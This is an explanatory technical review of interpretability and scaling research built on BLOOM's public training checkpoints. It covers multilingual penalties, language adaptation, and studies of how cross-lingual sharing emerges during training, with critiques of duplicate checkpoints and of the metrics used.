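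Scaling laws fitted to intermediate checkpoints will probably have a biased β, because a high learning rate worsens early checkpoints more than late ones. BLOOM's learning rate schedule creates this problem, and so does Pythia's, despite its 154 checkpoints. Comparing models of different sizes at the same token count is safer, because their learning rates have fallen by similar proportions. However, all five BLOOM models have usable files at only two shared token counts.

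### The cost of covering many languages

The "curse of multilinguality" is the idea that a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as it covers more of them. Biderman and colleagues tested this by comparing BLOOM with Pythia and OPT on English benchmarks, and found the penalty small and inconsistent. BLOOM scored lower on three tests (LAMBADA, PIQA and WSC) but apparently not on five others.

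Their published scores allow a stricter comparison. Excluding embeddings, BLOOM-1.7B is almost exactly the same size as Pythia-1.4B, and BLOOM-560M as Pythia-410M. The scores below are percentages of correct answers with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | BLOOM-560M | Pythia-410M | BLOOM-1.7B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 34.1 | 51.6 | 46.2 | 61.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 63.7 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
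| ARC-Easy (school science) | 47.6 | 52.1 | 56.2 | 60.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 22.1 | 21.3 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun reference) | 50.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 80.4 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 21.7 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.0 |

In this comparison BLOOM also trails on ARC-Easy, by more than four points in both pairs, with a standard error of about one point on each score. Most of the differences on the last four tests are small enough to be chance. The table leaves out WSC because many models of different sizes score exactly 36.5% and a few score 63.5%, as they would if they gave the same answer to every question.

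The penalty looks real but uneven, ranging from very large on LAMBADA to nothing measurable on LogiQA. It may come from BLOOM having read less English, rather than from its training on other languages. English makes up about 30% of ROOTS, so BLOOM read roughly a third as much English as Pythia did. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained only on that English portion.

### Adding new languages at each size

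The five sizes have been more useful for studying what happens after training. In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) added eight languages, one at a time, to models from 560M to 7.1B: German, Russian, Bulgarian, Thai, Turkish, Greek, Korean and Guarani. They used at most 100,000 text samples per language and trained on about 200 million tokens, less than a thousandth of BLOOM's original training data.

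Continued training, which updates the whole model, worked best for the 560M model. Above 3 billion parameters, adapters, which are small added components trained while the original parameters stay fixed, did better and took less compute to train. Earlier work on models under a billion parameters had also favoured continued training, so testing only the smallest BLOOM model would have led to the wrong conclusion for the larger ones.

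Larger models generally gained more from adaptation, but the gains did not increase steadily with size. Scores on some tasks, including the German part of XNLI, fell as model size increased from 560M to 1.7B parameters. In Russian, the 1.7B model predicted text better than the 1.1B model but did worse on a pronoun test. A smooth scaling law for loss therefore poorly predicts how well an adapted model will do on a particular task. For Guarani, which had only 30,000 training sentences, adaptation helped only models with more than 3 billion parameters.

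Two things complicate these results. Several of the tests come from XNLI, which has the same questions in every language, and the FLORES results suggest that memorized test material can carry over from one language to another. The new languages, which BLOOM did not officially cover, were also not entirely new to it. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), the paper that introduced BLOOMZ, reports that an automatic language check on a 1% sample of ROOTS identified 0.21% of the text as German, 0.05% as Bulgarian and 0.03% each as Russian, Greek and Turkish. Of 341 billion tokens, 0.21% would be about 700 million, more than three times as much text as Yong and colleagues used to teach the models German.

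## How one model learns many languages: studies from 2024 to 2026

Researchers returned to BLOOM to study how a model connects languages. Pythia suited research on memorization but was less useful here because its training text was mostly English. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (June 2025), Riemenschneider and Frank called BLOOM "the only recent collection" of multilingual models with public training checkpoints, which was about right at the time.

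The main puzzle is cross-lingual transfer, in which a multilingual model fine-tuned on a task only in English can often do the same task in Spanish or Hindi. Predicting the next token doesn't require a model to process two languages in the same way, so the shared processing must develop at some point in training. At least five studies have used BLOOM's checkpoints to look for that point.

### Shared neurons for grammar

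Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that carry grammatical information. A neuron here is one coordinate of the vector that represents a word inside a layer, so the 560M model has 1,024 per layer and the 1.7B model has 2,048. Using annotated sentences in 13 languages, they trained a simple classifier for each language and grammatical feature, for example to tell singular from plural, and searched for the 50 neurons that helped it most. They measured the overlap between two languages as the share of these 50 neurons that the languages have in common.

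Two random lists of 50 neurons would share 4.9% of them by chance in the 560M model, but only 2.4% in the 1.7B model, which has more neurons. In the finished 560M model, the average overlap was 15% for tense and 7% for case, so the result for case is barely above chance. The 560M model also had the highest overlap of the three sizes for most of training, probably in part because its vectors are shorter.

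To measure transfer, they fine-tuned each checkpoint on English examples and tested it in other languages on XNLI and part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on). The table gives the correlations between neuron overlap and test scores.

| Model | Usable checkpoints | XNLI, languages averaged | Tagging, languages averaged | XNLI, each language separately | Tagging, each language separately |
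|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 6 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 8 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The averaged correlations are high for the two smaller models, but each series includes one of the two suspect checkpoints, where overlap and transfer both collapsed. One such point among six or eight can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The 1.7B model has no suspect checkpoint, and neither of its averaged correlations is statistically significant, although significance would be hard to reach with only four points. The correlations for separate languages remain credible in all three models. Languages that share more neurons with English seem to transfer better, but this relationship partly reflects differences between languages rather than changes during training.

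Overlap rose without any drop in the 1.7B model, and Wang and colleagues suggested that smaller models are more likely to pass through bad stretches of training. If the two suspect files are faulty, the contrast between the 1.7B model and the smaller ones disappears. The usable 1.7B checkpoints run only from step 50,000 to step 200,000, so they could not show a drop after that.

XNLI is a weak test for BLOOM because ROOTS contains some XNLI material. A model is exposed to more of that material as training continues, so its XNLI score could rise without any change in how it connects languages. The tagging results are similar, so the evidence for a link between overlap and transfer does not depend on XNLI.

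### From separate concepts to shared ones

Riemenschneider and Frank studied meaning instead of grammar. They hypothesized that a model first forms separate representations of "house" and "casa", then merges them because it has limited capacity. They examined the models without fine-tuning them, since transfer scores can also reflect superficial similarities such as shared words.

They first tested how well a classifier could identify a sentence's language from the vector of one random token. In the 560M model at step 1,000, the classifier did well in every layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose in the next layers, fell through the middle layers and recovered near the last layer, where the model has to produce a word in a particular language.

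Next they looked for "expert neurons" for 200 concepts, such as earthquake and joy. An expert neuron is a unit in the feed-forward networks whose activity separates sentences containing a concept from sentences without it. They machine-translated English sentences into the other languages and compared the 500 best neurons for each language. Late in training, any two languages shared about a sixth of them. The 560M model has 98,304 hidden units in its feed-forward networks, so two random lists of 500 would share only about 0.5%. Machine translation may have inflated the overlap by keeping the sentences close to the English wording, but it probably doesn't explain a thirtyfold difference.

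The sharing was strongest in layers 10 to 17, and most of the increase came before step 100,000. Related languages aligned most closely, including Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. These four have different scripts, so shared pieces of words cannot fully explain the alignment. The 7.1B model showed the same trends in a smaller test with 100 concepts.

In a final experiment, Riemenschneider and Frank set the expert neurons for a concept to their usual values when that concept is present, then had the 560M model generate text without a prompt. With neurons identified from Spanish text, the model produced mostly Spanish at step 10,000 but mostly English at step 400,000. An unprompted model might produce mostly English anyway, because English is the largest language in ROOTS. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons had stopped encoding the language more than it shows that the model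 had moved its concepts into English. Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages of the outputs but gave only examples to show that the text stayed on topic. Neurons identified from Swahili text did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

The step-10,000 file used in this experiment is one of the duplicates, identical to the file for step 500,000. Riemenschneider and Frank kept it under the earlier label. In their results, the checkpoints from 100,000 to 400,000 steps all look much alike, while this file resembles the one for step 1,000 in how easily the language can be identified from every layer. A checkpoint from step 500,000 should look more like the later ones, which suggests that the step-10,000 label is probably right and the step-500,000 checkpoint is missing.

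BLOOM's checkpoints are too far apart to show much of what happens before step 100,000. Riemenschneider and Frank therefore trained a 257M-parameter model on equal amounts of text in 16 languages, saving it at every power of two up to step 131,072 and at every 5,000 steps. The run took three days on one processor and produced 44 checkpoints, more than BigScience released for all five small BLOOM models together. By step 512, the model had separate clusters for Cyrillic and Latin scripts and for language families. Germanic and Romance languages aligned more closely with each other than with the Bantu languages, although all use the Latin alphabet.

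### Shared circuits for verb endings

Overlapping neurons show where a model stores information but not how the model uses it. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how a model chooses the present-tense verb ending that matches the subject. Each of their prompts contained a verb, a request for its present tense and, at the end, a pronoun.

They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the pronoun, for example "I" and "she". They then copied the output of one attention head from the run with the right pronoun into the run with the wrong one, and measured how far the model moved back towards the right ending:

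recovery = (Δ patched − Δ wrong) / (Δ right − Δ wrong)

Here Δ is the model's score for the right ending minus its score for the competing one. A recovery of 0 means the head made no difference, and 1 means it restored the preference completely. Repeating this for every head gives a map of which heads matter, with 384 values for the 1.7B model (24 layers of 16 heads). Gidi and colleagues then correlated the maps of different languages.

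Across six fully trained models from five families, including BLOOM-7.1B, the maps of languages with verb endings had an average correlation of 0.59. English was more similar to those languages in the third person singular, where English verbs change, than elsewhere. Whether languages share the operation seems to depend on whether they need it in that context.

The training analysis, in an appendix, covers only BLOOM-1.7B. Similarity between languages tended to rise over training, with more noise in the recovery measure above than in a looser one. Gidi and colleagues used all eight checkpoints, including both duplicate pairs, and did not mention the duplication. Their series therefore contains only six different models, and it must be flat between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and between 250,000 and 300,000 because the two checkpoints in each pair are the same file. They observed that similarity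 for some language pairs rises early and then plateaus, but the last part of any such plateau is an artefact. The general rise may well be real, but they did not report it separately for the four reliable checkpoints.

Even a real rise in similarity would not show that separate circuits had merged, because similarity would also increase if the languages had shared a circuit from the moment it formed. A model that cannot yet conjugate verbs has no circuit for conjugation, so its maps are mostly noise, and noise in one language does not correlate with noise in another. The Spanish text from the step-10,000 checkpoint is better evidence for an early language-specific phase.

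### Did sharing appear suddenly?

Holmström and colleagues made a stronger claim about timing, that sharing emerges through "abrupt phase transitions". They based it on two measures, each computed for each layer from 10,000 tokens in each of ten languages.

The first is GMM dominance, or λ. The researchers use a standard statistical method to find the few directions in which the token vectors vary most, keeping enough to cover 98% of the variation. Within that reduced space, they fit a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian) to each language. λ is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. If ten languages were indistinguishable, about one token in ten would fit its own cloud best, so λ would be about 0.9.

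The other measure, interlingual local overlap (ILO), uses the whole vector. For each token, it finds the five most similar tokens from any language. A language's bridge score B is the share of its tokens whose five neighbours include at least three other languages. Its reachability score R is the share of the other languages that turn up as neighbours of any of its tokens. The two are combined as

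ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

and averaged over languages. R is probably close to 1 with 10,000 tokens per language, in which case an ILO of 0.40 means that about a quarter of tokens have such mixed neighbourhoods.

In BLOOM-1.1B, λ rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000. In BLOOM-560M, it never rose above 0.26. But after the instruction training that produced BLOOMZ-560M, λ reached 0.84.

The 1.1B model has no checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 100,000, a gap of about 47 billion tokens, or 14% of training. The rise across this gap was large, but it is unclear whether it was steady or sudden.

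λ is also an unreliable measure of sharing, as Holmström and colleagues themselves demonstrated. The cause is anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions and to vary mainly along a few of them. In BLOOM-7.1B, two directions out of 4,096 account for at least 98% of the variation at the layer where λ peaks, so λ ignores the rest. A classifier restricted to those main directions could not identify the language at all. One that used only the ignored directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The information about language had moved to where λ does not look.

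Comparing the finished models shows how much this matters. The transfer score in the table is each model's average score on five tasks in languages other than English, after it was fine-tuned in English.

| Model | Peak λ | Directions for 98% of variation | Directions for 90% | Peak ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 20 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | over 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
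| BLOOM-1.7B | over 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| BLOOM-3B | over 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

λ more than triples between the two smallest models, but ILO and transfer barely change. Transfer improves most between the 1.7B and 3B models, where λ is already high. Holmström and colleagues state that the division between models with two main directions and models with many does not depend on the 98% cutoff. But at 90%, the 560M model has two directions like all the others. Its failure to make the jump may mean only that it narrowly missed a cutoff. The other two studies that examined this model found plenty of sharing in it.

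In the largest models, BLOOM-3B and BLOOM-7.1B, λ was already high in the middle layers at step 1,000, after at most a billion tokens. These early values probably reflect anisotropy rather than shared meaning, because concepts in the 7.1B model were still becoming more aligned long after that.

ILO is a better measure than λ. Across 21 models from five families, its rank correlation with transfer was 0.90, compared with 0.52 for λ. XNLI is also one of the five transfer tasks in this comparison, but ILO's correlation was between 0.73 and 0.87 on each of the other four. ILO values for individual checkpoints would therefore be the best test of an abrupt transition, but Holmström and colleagues published them only as shaded charts without numbers. Their descriptions of those charts also conflict. In the main text they write that λ and ILO jump "in lockstep" in the 1.1B model, but in the appendix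 they describe ILO in BLOOM as rising "more gradually".

Instruction training gives the same contrast. It quadrupled λ in the 560M model but raised ILO from 0.25 to 0.37, and ILO rose by 0.09 to 0.15 at every size. Some of this may be because the token samples come from FLORES-200, which BLOOMZ had already seen in its instruction data.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) examines the 1.1B model at 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, which covers the same gap. It extracts features (patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable in the text) and compares them across checkpoints. Early features were often specific to one language, and later ones more often worked across several. But the earliest checkpoint already had a feature that responded to plural nouns in six languages, including Arabic, English and Hindi, so some sharing between languages existed before λ jumped.

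A gradual rise fits this evidence better, though a fast change inside the gap remains possible. Retraining the 1.1B model through its first 52 billion tokens with closely spaced checkpoints would show which happened. This would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, using the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, or roughly ten days on one modern processor.

### BLOOM and newer open models

Researchers can now study training checkpoints from multilingual models other than BLOOM. Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a 3B multilingual model with public checkpoints, in July 2025, and Holmström and colleagues used 29 of those checkpoints. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo 3 7B, a mainly English model.

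| | Small BLOOM models | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes with checkpoints | Five, 560M to 7.1B | One, 3B | One, 7B |
| Training tokens | 341 billion | 11.2 trillion | 5.9 trillion |
| Languages | 46 | Six supported, plus some Arabic, Chinese and Russian | Mainly English |
| Earliest checkpoint studied | Step 1,000, at most 1 billion tokens | Step 40,000, about 95 billion tokens | None from the earliest phase |
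| Language shares | Published in detail | About 12% multilingual web text, no detailed breakdown | Not designed for multilingual research |

SmolLM3 has many more checkpoints than any small BLOOM model, but they start too late to test the claimed transition. Its λ was already 0.81 at step 40,000, when it had been trained on nearly twice as many tokens as BLOOM-1.1B had at step 100,000. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models start to prefer correct word forms by about 100 million tokens. OLMo 3 also lacks public checkpoints from around that point, and BLOOM's first checkpoints probably come slightly too late to show this change.

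SmolLM3 is probably the better choice for work on the later stages of training, because it is closer to current models and has no known duplicates. But it cannot be used to study how sharing changes with model size, and its few languages are mostly European and well resourced. BLOOM covers many more languages, although Holmström and colleagues made little use of this. Four of their ten test languages (German, Japanese, Russian and Turkish) are not among BLOOM's official languages, which probably lowers its scores relative to newer families. They also could not test how a language's share of the training text affects sharing, because BLOOM was the only one of their five model families with detailed public figures on this.
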